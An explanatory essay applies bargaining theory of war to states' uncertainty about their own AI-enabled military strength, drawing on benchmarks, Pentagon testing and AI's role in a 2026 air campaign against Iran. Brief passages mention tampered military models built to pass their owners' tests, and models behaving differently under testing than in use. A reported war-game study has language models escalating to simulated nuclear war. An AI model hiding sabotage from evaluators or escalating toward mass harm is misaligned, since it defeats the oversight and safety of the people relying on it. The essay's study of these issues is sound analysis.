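# Uncertainty about One's Own AI-Enabled Military Strength and the Risk of War

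## What does bargaining theory assume a state knows about itself?

In political science, the bargaining theory of war treats war as a failed negotiation. Two states want the same thing, such as a province or influence over a neighbour's foreign policy. They can divide it by agreement or fight over it, and each compares any offer with what it expects to get by fighting. Military strength therefore matters even without a war, because the stronger state can hold out for a larger share.

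Most versions of bargaining theory assume that each state has a good idea of its own strength but is uncertain about its rival's. Military AI makes this assumption less safe. A defence ministry that has bought software to pick out targets, steer drones or plan operations may have little idea how much the software would help in a real war, and its enemy may know no better. Whether this makes war more likely depends a good deal on which states are uncertain and what they are uncertain about.

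### Why war is a puzzle

War kills people, destroys equipment and stops trade, and it ends with the two sides holding some division of whatever they were fighting over. If they had agreed on that division beforehand, both would have been better off.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that most accounts of why wars happen don't explain what kept the two sides from reaching a deal instead. Showing that a government expected to gain more from a war than it would lose isn't enough, because a deal might have given it the gain without the loss. Fearon accepted that irrational leaders, and leaders who start wars whose costs fall on other people, matter in practice. He set them aside to examine the harder case, in which two rational governments consider the costs and fight anyway.

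### The basic model

Two states, A and B, are dividing a pie of size 1, which stands for whatever they dispute. A peaceful deal gives A a share x and leaves B with 1 − x. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes the whole pie. Each side also suffers losses from fighting, cA for A and cB for B, measured on the same scale as the pie. On average, war is therefore worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B.

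A prefers a deal to war if its share is above p − cA. B prefers a deal if it keeps more than 1 − p − cB, which is the same as saying that A's share is below p + cB. Any division between those two points beats war for both:

p − cA < x < p + cB

This is the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, so as long as war costs something, the range exists.

Suppose two states, A and B, are evenly matched, so that A's chance of winning a war, p, is 0.5, and war would cost each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.4 to each, and fighting would destroy the remaining 0.2. Any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 of the pie leaves both better off than war. If A gets stronger and p rises to 0.7, the range stays 0.2 wide because the costs of war haven't changed, but A's greater strength moves it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A would now reject an even split, which both sides would have accepted before.

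(The costs are relative to the stakes. Two states with little to gain from beating each other have high costs in this sense, even if neither expects much damage.)

The result rests on a few assumptions. The disputed good must be divisible, or the states must have some way to compensate each other. Leaders must not enjoy gambling on war. And p must have a true value. Fearon notes that states may hold conflicting estimates of p, but if they are rational, they know that only one probability can be right, and so they know that some deal exists that both would prefer to war. The bargaining range exists even if nobody knows p, but the states may still fail to find a deal within it.

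### Private information and the risk of asking for more

Fearon's main answer to the puzzle is that states have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. Private information is something one side knows about its strength or its costs of war that the other doesn't.

In his simplest version, A makes a demand that B can either accept or fight over. Suppose both agree that p is 0.5, but A knows only that B's cost of war is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If A asks for 0.5, B will accept whatever its cost. If A asks for 0.55, B will fight if its cost is below 0.05, which has a 25% chance of being true. With A's own cost at 0.1, asking for 0.55 gives A about 0.51 on average, slightly more than asking for 0.5. Asking for 0.6 raises the chance of war to 50% and brings the average back down to 0.5. So A does best by asking for 0.55, even though this carries a 25% chance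 of a war that neither side wants. Unless its own costs are large, a state in A's position will run some risk of war, because a bigger demand brings a better deal if B accepts.

A can't learn B's costs by asking B. If a claim to be willing to fight got B a smaller demand, B would make the claim whether or not it was true. German leaders reasoned like this in July 1914. Russia warned that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Costly actions such as mobilising troops are more believable, though partly because they themselves risk causing war. States also have reasons to hide their strength as well as to exaggerate it, since explaining how they plan to win can spoil the plan.

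Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem, in which both sides can see a deal they would prefer to war, but at least one can't trust the other to keep it once the balance of power has changed.

### Where self-knowledge enters

In the formal version of that example, chance determines B's cost of war, and B knows the result but A doesn't. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay 2011) sets up a much more general framework, meant to cover any bargaining procedure two states might use, but it also starts by assuming that each state has private information about its own ability to fight. An earlier draft of the paper (Fey and Ramsay 2007) gave the quality of a country's military and its combat strategy as examples of what a state might know.

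Bargaining theory's assumption that a state knows its own strength is a fair simplification for much of military history. A general staff has usually seen its troops train and read its supply returns, and it knows its war plans. Fearon used the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 as an illustration. The Japanese army was relatively untested, and the Russians and most European observers expected Russia to win. Japan's leaders knew much more about what a decade of reform and training had done for their army, and they had better intelligence on Russian forces in the region. They couldn't convey this simply by announcing it, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe them.

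The Japanese chief of staff told the council that decided on war with Russia that Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about its army than Russia did, but it was still very unsure how a war would go. Private information in the ordinary sense only requires a state to know something its rival doesn't. Formal models usually go further and assume that the state knows its own strength or costs exactly. This assumption does little harm when the state's knowledge is good, but it matters more when a large part of its strength comes from a system that has never been used in a war.

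The assumption already appears in writing about AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations to a race for superintelligence and describes the informational one as private information that states have "about their own capabilities."

Some bargaining models don't assume that a state knows its own strength. In *Learning When to Fight*, Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026) point out that the usual models take gaps in information as given, while real states spend money to find out how strong they are through secret exercises, weapons tests and proxy wars. They cite the 1999 Zapad exercises, which Russia held partly to judge how aggressive its foreign policy should be. In their model, a state starts without knowing its own strength and decides whether to pay to learn it.

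### Blainey's older account

The idea that a state can misjudge its own strength predates the formal models. In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey concluded from the international wars fought since 1700 that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. A Kirkus review from the time quoted the book's description of war as "a dispute about measurements." In Blainey's account, fighting settles the dispute, and peace returns once the two sides roughly agree on who is stronger.

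Suppose A and B each think they have a 70% chance of winning a war. If fighting would cost each of them 0.1 of the pie, neither will accept less than 0.6, and no division can give them both that much. In general, the bargaining range disappears when the sum of the two estimates exceeds 1 by more than the combined costs of war. Political scientists call this overconfidence on both sides mutual optimism, and they disagree about whether it could lead rational states to war.

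Blainey thought states misjudged themselves as well as their enemies. A Hoover Institution review of his book quotes one of his sources, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, Germany's chancellor in 1914. Bethmann said that many Germans had given in to the temptation of "overestimating our enormous forces" compared with those of the rest of the world.

Fearon objected that Blainey had described a disagreement without explaining how sensible people could disagree. He saw three possible sources: leaders might be carried away by emotion, the world might be so complicated that analysts with the same facts reach different conclusions, or each side might have facts that the other lacks. He counted only the last as a fully rational explanation, because he assumed that rational people with the same evidence would reach the same estimate (economists call this a common prior). He also pointed out that states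 can agree completely about who would win and still fight, as in the example above, where A was unsure only about B's costs.

Still, Fearon gave some weight to Blainey's argument. If private information about strength drove crises, a government that met unexpected resistance should conclude that its enemy was stronger than it had thought, and lower its estimate of its own chances of winning. Fearon wrote that he didn't know of a single clear case of leaders doing so, although leaders often revise their view of how willing the other side is to fight. He allowed that the difficulty of working out a complicated problem might be a more important source of disagreements about power than private information. That seems a reasonable guess for a new and poorly understood technology.

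### Unsure about whom, and about what

A state can be uncertain about its rival, which is the standard case, about its own strength, or about what its rival knows, including whether the rival knows its own strength. Theorists call the third kind higher-order uncertainty. Suppose state A buys an AI system for directing artillery and then refuses a compromise. State B may be able to infer something from the refusal about how well the system works if A has tested it thoroughly, but it can infer little if A is only guessing, and B may not know whether A has tested it.

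The subject of the uncertainty also matters. Private-value uncertainty is about something that affects only one side's payoff from war, usually that side's costs or how much it cares about the prize. Fey and Ramsay give the example of Britain in the 1930s, which had a fairly good picture of German armaments but didn't know how far Hitler would go to get the territory he wanted. Common-value uncertainty is about something that affects both sides' payoffs, above all who would win. Uncertainty about the quality of the Japanese army in 1904 was of this kind, because a better Japanese army would raise Japan's chances of winning and lower Russia's by the same amount.

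Gibilisco and colleagues put both kinds into one model. A state has some unknown amount of extra strength. A fraction λ of it, between 0 and 1, raises the state's chance of winning, and the rest lowers its cost of war. If the extra strength is 0.1, the state's payoff from war rises by 0.1 whatever λ is. The rival's payoff falls by 0.1 if λ is 1 and doesn't change if λ is 0.

The distinction affects how hard it is to keep the peace. If both sides know p and are unsure only about costs, a deal that gives each a share equal to its chance of winning is better than war for both, whatever their costs. This simple solution is unavailable when they are unsure about p itself. Fey and Ramsay show that if each side has private information about its strength and the costs of war are low enough, every bargaining procedure that lets either side reject a deal carries some risk of war.

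### What counts as AI-enabled military strength

With AI, better target recognition might raise an army's chance of winning a war, and unmanned vehicles might reduce the number of soldiers it loses in a war it would have won anyway. AI-enabled military strength is therefore best defined as how much AI raises a state's chance of winning a war or reduces its losses from fighting one.

In the earlier example, suppose AI raises A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6 and halves its cost of war to 0.05. War is now worth 0.55 to A, up from 0.4, and the bargaining range runs from 0.55 to 0.7. B's payoff from war falls from 0.4 to 0.3 because A is more likely to win. A's lower cost doesn't directly hurt B, but it raises the minimum A will accept in a settlement.

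This differs from the quality of a model, since a mediocre model that guides thousands of cheap drones might add a lot to either number, while an excellent one that never leaves the laboratory adds nothing. The value also depends on the enemy, because a system that does well against one army may be useless against another that can jam its communications. There may therefore be no single figure for a system's value, even apart from the difficulty of measuring it.

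### Four conditions

A state that "doesn't know its own AI strength" could be in at least four different situations. Suppose state A has a new AI system for guiding drones, which might raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to anything up to 0.7.

In shared ignorance, both sides have the same limited information. Both put A's chance of winning at about 0.6, so they agree even though they may both be wrong.

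When the two sides have differing private estimates, each has evidence that the other has not seen. A has run a secret exercise that went well, and B has run simulations in which its jammers beat the drones. Both sets of results are noisy, so A learns something about its own strength from the exercise but remains uncertain.

With secret learning, A could find out what the system is worth by paying for a realistic trial, and B can't tell whether A has held the trial, let alone what happened in it.

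A state has misplaced confidence when it draws a firmer conclusion than its evidence supports. A takes one good exercise as proof and bargains as though its chance of winning were 0.7, when the results would fit almost anything between 0.5 and 0.7. More or less secrecy would not necessarily change that. By Bethmann Hollweg's account, much of Germany had this misplaced confidence in 1914.

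## Why is AI's military value hard for its owner to measure?

A defence ministry that tests an AI system gets a score, such as the share of vehicles the software recognises in a set of photographs. For bargaining, the ministry needs to know how much the system would raise the state's chance of winning a war or cut its losses. To estimate that from the score, it has to judge whether the test measured a useful ability and drew out everything the system can do. It also has to guess how that ability would hold up against an enemy and how well its own forces would use it.

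Doubts at each step compound. Suppose the drone software from the earlier example would raise A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7 if it worked as well in war as in the test. A's analysts think the move from test range to battlefield could remove up to half of that gain, enemy countermeasures up to half of what is left, and the army's own difficulties with the drones up to half of the remainder. The gain is then between 0.025 and 0.2, and A's chance of winning is between 0.525 and 0.7. If each side's losses from fighting equal 0.1, the bargaining range is 0.2 wide, so A's uncertainty about its own software, which spans 0.175, is nearly as wide as the whole bargaining range.

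### Getting a model to show what it can do

Engineers train a modern AI model on a very large amount of data rather than programming its abilities one by one, so they have to find out by experiment what it has learned. The results depend on how they run the experiment. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models are sensitive to minor changes in the wording of a question. A model may also do better if it has more computing time to reason before answering, if it can use tools such as a program for running code, or if its developer trains it further on similar tasks. Capability elicitation is the effort to find the combination of these conditions under which the model performs best.

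The setup can make a very large difference to a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) made up of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results for OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra from ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark. In November 2026 the model scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

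ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers an earlier version of the model, explains how the setups differ. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write as it plays. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories so the model can keep using them. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% in the adapted one, at about $19,000.

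ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did. On the standard setup, the model's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, but it scored 35.2% with effort set to none. On the adapted setup, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort setting. How much reasoning effort appears to matter therefore depends on which setup is tested.

A test can understate a model's ability for reasons that even its developer doesn't see at first. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was "puzzled" by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already solved longstanding open problems in mathematics. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the model had scored 7.8% because the official setup discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI had reason to doubt the low scores because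 it knew what the model had done elsewhere. A defence ministry testing a model on a secret task that nobody else has tried may have nothing to compare a low score with, and may therefore believe it.

A test score is therefore usually a lower bound on how well the model can do on these tasks, and it doesn't show how much better the model could do with more effort from the tester. The 70.3% score was 30 points too low, which became clear only after somebody ran the other setup. The 100% score doesn't show whether the model could handle much harder games.

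Even this bound does not always hold. A model that saw the test questions during training can get a score that overstates its ability, and a model may behave differently in testing than in use. The bound also applies only to the tasks in the test, so it does not guarantee any level of performance on a battlefield.

ARC Prize reports both figures because the standard setup compares models on equal terms, while the adapted one gives each model the features its developer designed for it. A defence ministry needs to know how the model performs in the setup its own forces will have, which might be a closed network with less computing power and older software. The user's skill also matters. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what its user wants, and so most useful to people who know how to set up a task for it. Two military staffs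 could therefore get quite different amounts of help from the same model.

### What a test measures

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts a model's capabilities with a person's height, which a tape can measure directly. Reasoning ability can't be measured that way, so researchers write tasks that they think require reasoning and treat the score as a sign of it. How well the score reflects reasoning ability is called construct validity, a term from psychology, where tests for things like personality raise the same problem.

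Bean and colleagues had 29 experts use a fixed list of questions to review 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they were supposed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query in response to a request in ordinary language. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, it is hard to tell whether a difference between two models is real or due to chance. Just over half offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

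These figures involve a lot of judgement. For the 46 papers that two experts reviewed, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also consists of published research benchmarks, and an army can write tests that are closer to its own needs. But it could easily make the same mistakes. AIME, one of the examples in the review, is a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model that does well on it may still struggle with larger numbers. An army could make a similar mistake by testing image recognition on photographs taken at its own training grounds in good flying weather.

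One way to check a test is to compare its scores with those from other tests. If scores on several mathematics benchmarks correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on unrelated tests, the benchmarks probably measure a common ability. This works for mathematics because there are many tests to compare. To check a test of military value, a state would want to compare its scores with the results of wars, but a system that has never been used in a war has no such results.

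Goldstein writes in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that there is no obvious way to convert the percentage of multiple-choice questions a model answers correctly into a chance of victory in a conflict between AI systems and people. Two human governments would have the same difficulty estimating their chances against each other. If a model improves from 80% to 90% on a test of military planning, it makes half as many mistakes, but its owner's chance of winning a war might rise by 0.001 or by 0.1, and the owner can't tell which from the test score.

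### Peacetime data and wartime enemies

A system can also do well on a good test and badly in a war because the cases it meets in the war differ from those its developers trained and tested it on. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of difference distribution shift.

Suppose a recognition system finds 98% of vehicles in the open and 60% of those under camouflage nets. If one in ten vehicles in the test pictures is under a net, the system finds about 94% overall. If the enemy covers six in ten of its vehicles with nets in wartime, the same software finds only about 75%.

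In war, the enemy causes part of the shift deliberately. An enemy that discovers the weakness will cover everything it has with nets, which lowers the figure to 60%, and will then look for something that works better. The test contains no pictures of whatever it finds. The system's owner can collect new pictures and retrain it, so its value over a whole war depends on which side adapts faster. A peacetime test of the software can't measure that.

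AI's military value is hardest to measure before a state's first war against an equally advanced rival. The state can study its rival's older equipment and have some of its own troops imitate the rival's tactics in exercises. But the rival has good reason to hide its best jamming methods and decoys until it needs them. It also hasn't yet developed its responses to a new AI system, so no one can have data on them. Wars elsewhere provide some evidence, but usually about a different enemy.

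Sabotage also makes AI's military value harder for its owner to measure. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate advanced AI systems, and warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised it. An attacker who had tampered with a military model would presumably make sure it still passed its owner's tests.

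A general-purpose model giving advice in a crisis is harder to predict than a system with a fixed job, such as recognising vehicles. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash (all now out of date), play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from a list of actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave the violent actions scores of up to 1,000, with 450 for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons, but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

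GPT-5.2 was restrained in crises without a deadline and lost all four of its games against the other models, but it won six out of eight when there was a deadline. Its median peak escalation level across games rose from 175, which stands for nuclear posturing, to 900, which is beyond an explicit threat of strategic nuclear attack.

Claude Sonnet 4 did the opposite, winning all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. Its own behavior hardly changed, with a median peak of about 850 in both settings. It won less often largely because GPT-5.2 was a much more dangerous opponent under a deadline. Anyone who had rated Claude on the open-ended games would have predicted its behavior correctly but overestimated how often it would win with a deadline.

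The other models also misjudged GPT-5.2, even though they could watch it play. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was far ahead on turn 11. GPT-5.2 hadn't carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won.

Twenty-one games is a small sample, and Payne also notes that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. In both games where GPT-5.2 ended up in all-out nuclear war, a random accident built into the simulation had raised its choice to that level. The exact cause may not matter much to a military buyer, though, because a tester who had seen only the open-ended scenarios would have judged GPT-5.2 cautious, whatever changed its behaviour in the others. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and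 Benz, 2026) describes earlier simulations with five other language models, in which some of the escalation was also sudden and hard to predict.

### From a working system to a stronger army

Even if the system works in war, it still has to make the army better at fighting. Much of its value can be lost during integration, which means fitting it into the sensors, weapons, staffs, training and doctrine through which it affects a war.

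Suppose an army's staff finds 20 targets a day and its guns have enough shells to attack 30. New software raises the number of targets found to 200, but the army can still attack only 30, so a tenfold improvement in finding targets produces 50% more attacks. To get more out of the software, the army would have to buy shells, train gunners and perhaps change who is allowed to approve a strike. If it did all that, the same software with the same test score would be worth far more. The gain would also depend partly on whether officers trusted the software too much or too little.

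Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, argues against what he calls the input theory of military AI, in which a country with better data, computing power and algorithms gets a stronger military more or less automatically. Gunpowder and aircraft were not of much use until countries made big changes to their doctrine and defence industries. Some countries never managed those changes, and some that did still lost their wars.

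Lindsay gives several reasons to expect the same of AI. Companies use it with the support of contracts, courts and reliable currencies, while military users face enemies who are trying to deceive and kill them. When predictions become easier to make, the things needed to use them, mainly good data and human judgement, also become more valuable, so military organisations that adopt AI tend to become more complicated. Getting infantry, artillery and aircraft to work together is already very difficult in the confusion of battle, and he expects AI to make coordination harder.

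The effect on the costs of war is just as unclear. Machines can replace soldiers in dangerous places, which ought to reduce losses. In Ukraine, however, both sides have used drones in a long war of attrition, and Lindsay thinks the drones have made it more of a contest of endurance. In the bargaining model, A's government has to estimate how its AI affects both p and cA, and it could be wrong about whether AI raises or lowers cA.

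In a short paper based on history and theory, with no measurements of its own, Lindsay argues that a government can't tell from a lead in data or computing power how much stronger its military has become. The gain could still be large. For example, an army that has already reorganised around drones might benefit greatly from a modest software improvement.

### Comparison with ships and missiles

Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles," and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. A navy can count its own destroyers and usually its rival's. Parts of an AI force can be counted too, such as drones or computer chips, but the number of drones is little help in judging how well the software flies them.

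Missiles also have physical properties that an instrument can measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the SS-20, which the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The two looked the same from the outside, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons they gave off. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what the parts of a neural network do, but their methods don't yet give conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept. Fujimoto and Benz are concerned with checking a rival's promises, but an owner examining its own model has to rely on the same methods, even though it has better access.

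A state can also test-fire its missiles. If it fires 20 and 18 hit, standard statistics put the true hit rate between about 70% and 99%. That range is wide, but it also applies to the next missile off the production line, because that missile will be much like the ones the state fired.

A missile's performance also stays roughly the same from one year to the next, while the performance of the best AI models can change greatly within months. In the spring of 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard setup. If a government had spent the summer studying the spring models, its findings could have been accurate for those models but out of date as a measure of what AI could do.

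### The case that AI isn't so different

Older weapons also surprised their owners. In the Second World War, American submarines carried the Mark 14 torpedo, which ran too deep and often failed to explode when it hit. The US Navy had fired very few with live warheads before the war, and did not correct the main faults until late 1943. The torpedo ran too deep partly because it had been tested with warheads lighter than the real ones, a mistake much like testing a recognition system on images unlike those it will process in use.

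In some ways software is easier to test than a torpedo. Testing doesn't destroy it, every copy is the same, and engineers can replay a failure as often as they like to check whether a change has fixed it. ARC Prize's most expensive run with GPT-6 Astra cost about $50,000, far less than a cruise missile. A developer can run a recognition system on 10,000 pictures overnight. If it gets 90% right, its true success rate on pictures of that kind is very likely between 89.4% and 90.6%, a much tighter estimate than the missile tests could give.

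This result applies only to pictures like those used in the test. More tests reduce the error that comes from chance, but they don't make the test pictures any more like what the system would see in a war. The figure's precision may make it look more relevant to war than it is.

The objection is partly right, because the enemy's reaction and the army's ability to absorb new equipment were also hard to predict for aircraft and gunpowder, as Lindsay's examples show. AI mostly adds uncertainty at the start of the process, when the owner may not know what the system can do even in a laboratory, and the system may change before anyone has finished assessing it. These problems are much worse for general-purpose models than for software with one job.

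### Which systems are easier to measure

Some software has a single task, such as finding tanks in images. Each image either contains a tank or doesn't, people can label thousands of them in advance, and the task is very close to what the army wants the software to do. Planning a campaign, by contrast, combines many smaller abilities, and there is no list of correct answers to grade it against. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 61% of the benchmarks tested composite abilities.

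It also matters how often the real world provides an answer, and how much the enemy can interfere with it.

| Use of AI | What the owner can check in peacetime | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting when engines will fail | Its forecasts against actual breakdowns, week after week | Wear under wartime conditions |
| Recognising vehicles in images | Error rates on thousands of labelled pictures | New decoys and camouflage |
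| Steering drones through jamming | Flights against its own jammers | The enemy's jammers, and how fast they change |
| Breaking into enemy computer networks | Attacks on copies of those networks | Whether the copies are accurate and up to date |
| Advising commanders in a crisis | Conduct in war games and exercises | Whether the advice would be any good in a real crisis |

The systems near the top of the table are easier to measure, but the measurements mostly concern the system itself. An air force may know to within a percentage point how often its software predicts an engine failure, and it can work out how many more aircraft will be ready to fly as a result. It would still have to estimate how much those extra aircraft would improve its chances in a war, just as it would if it had bought them.

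Savings in lives are somewhat easier to estimate than changes in the chance of winning. If an army replaces the drivers in its supply convoys with software, it knows how many people it no longer sends out, and it may have a fair idea from past wars of how many of them would have died. It can then estimate how much its expected losses fall, as long as the convoys still get through and the change doesn't make the war last longer.

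## What have testing and combat told militaries so far?

By the end of 2026 the United States had used AI to help plan a major air campaign, and Russia and Ukraine were both flying AI-guided drones. China had never used its military AI in a war. Each of these militaries knows more about its systems than it makes public. But most of the evidence is about how fast the software works or how often a weapon hits, and estimating the chance of winning a war from that takes several more steps.

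### The Pentagon's test office

A weapon's developer usually tests whether the weapon meets its specifications. Operational testing comes later and checks whether ordinary troops can do their job with the weapon in realistic conditions. In the United States, the armed services run these tests. A Pentagon office called the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees them and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983 after problems with weapons. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) mentions the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed in tests.

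In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 106 of those 126 posts were filled at the time. Hegseth wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and that the cuts would save $300 million a year. Military Times reports that the office was back up to 45 posts by September 2025.

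A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The staff who assess weapons told the auditors that they now had more programmes each, some in fields they didn't know well. One of the gaps in expertise was in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that stops many drones. The staff also lost access to test data for about two months.

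The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 projects on a fast track that skips some of the usual steps for buying weapons. Staff worried that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid tests the law would otherwise require.

GAO concluded that the cuts raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls," but it reported no confirmed case. The fast track covers many kinds of weapons, not only those that use AI, so the figure of 15 in 110 doesn't show how much military AI goes untested.

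Cutting the test office reduces what the government knows about its weapons, not how well they work. If a drone loses its target in the rain and no one has tested it in the rain, the government may count on it in a crisis and turn down a deal that it should have taken.

American testing also had problems before the cuts had taken full effect. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the Pentagon's rules with the practices of companies that bring complicated products to market quickly. These companies involve testers early and test repeatedly as the product changes. The Pentagon's rules for buying software included some of these practices, but the rules covering most of its weapons spending largely didn't. GAO made 13 recommendations, and in March 2026 the Pentagon was still working on them.

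By 31 July 2026 the test office had also taken all its unclassified annual reports off its website. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that members of Congress have demanded an explanation. The Pentagon still has the reports, so their removal mainly affects outsiders, including rival governments, while the staff cuts affect what the Pentagon itself can find out.

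### The case for speed

The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, set out its AI strategy in a memo that Hegseth signed on 9 January. The memo requires the military to be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. It also lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove and sets up a board that can waive any requirement not written into law.

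Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and that commercial models improve too quickly for the military to rely on ones that are months or years old. He wants troops to try new systems, report problems within days and get updates before the enemy can adapt. He accepts that some systems will not behave as intended, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." In a speech in November 2025, he said he meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," meaning that he would rather buy some equipment that turns out badly than leave troops waiting for equipment they need.

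This view has some merit, because a year-long test would assess a model that is no longer in use, and practice at updating AI systems would be valuable in a long war. The memo also provides for some measurement, with plans for better simulations and an order to track how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions.

But learning from use works best when users soon find out whether the system was right, as they do with predictions of engine failure. A staff officer who asks a model how to defend Taiwan may never find out whether the answer was good. Thirty days is also a short time even to learn what a new model can do.

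Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, support removing many of the old barriers but argue that the Pentagon hasn't built up the capacity to evaluate what it deploys. They argue that if nobody has worked out how a model fails, its users will learn not to trust it and will work around it. The January strategy called for first demonstrations of its main AI projects within six months. They write that the Pentagon missed this deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status by August.

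The Pentagon's oversight of AI also has gaps. The department had 378 reported uses of AI in February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). A small division for "responsible AI" is supposed to help the rest of the department test and monitor its AI, but it had filled only three of its ten posts, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The department-wide council on these issues didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

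GAO also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. For three of the projects, respondents weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The survey covered only ten of 378 projects, and it asked about procedures rather than how well the systems worked. Still, if nobody checks a system's outputs once troops are using it, the Pentagon won't get the feedback that Hegseth's approach relies on.

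### The air campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives a partial breakdown from the White House, which counted more than 2,000 command posts and similar targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets.

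The military planned many of these strikes with the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains how the system works. Maven combines video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports on one map. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources. Image recognition software draws a yellow box around anything that might be a target. The user can then check the target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result. Before Maven, staff had to move this information between eight or nine separate systems.

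Maven also included Anthropic's language model Claude during the campaign. Staff can use language models to ask questions in ordinary English, summarise reports and look for patterns in thousands of detections. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the *Washington Post*, write that the military used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

A count of targets struck measures output, not the result of the war. The Pentagon has also published figures for how much its staff used the software, which are even less informative about that result. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that users at one point went through about 20 billion tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). When the reporter asked what this use was producing, the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from Iran. It also declined to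 comment on Maven's performance when Al-Monitor (2026) asked.

Some strikes in the count had no military value. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Press reports have blamed the United States and pointed to outdated intelligence.

Even accurate strikes vary a lot in value. Suppose planners could hit 500 targets on the first day without AI and 1,000 with it. They would presumably hit the most important ones first either way. If the first 500 account for 80% of the list's military value, doubling the number of strikes increases the damage to Iran's forces by only 25%. If the planners could have hit the other 500 a few days later anyway, the software has mostly saved time. That could still matter a great deal if Iran would have used those days to hide its missile launchers.

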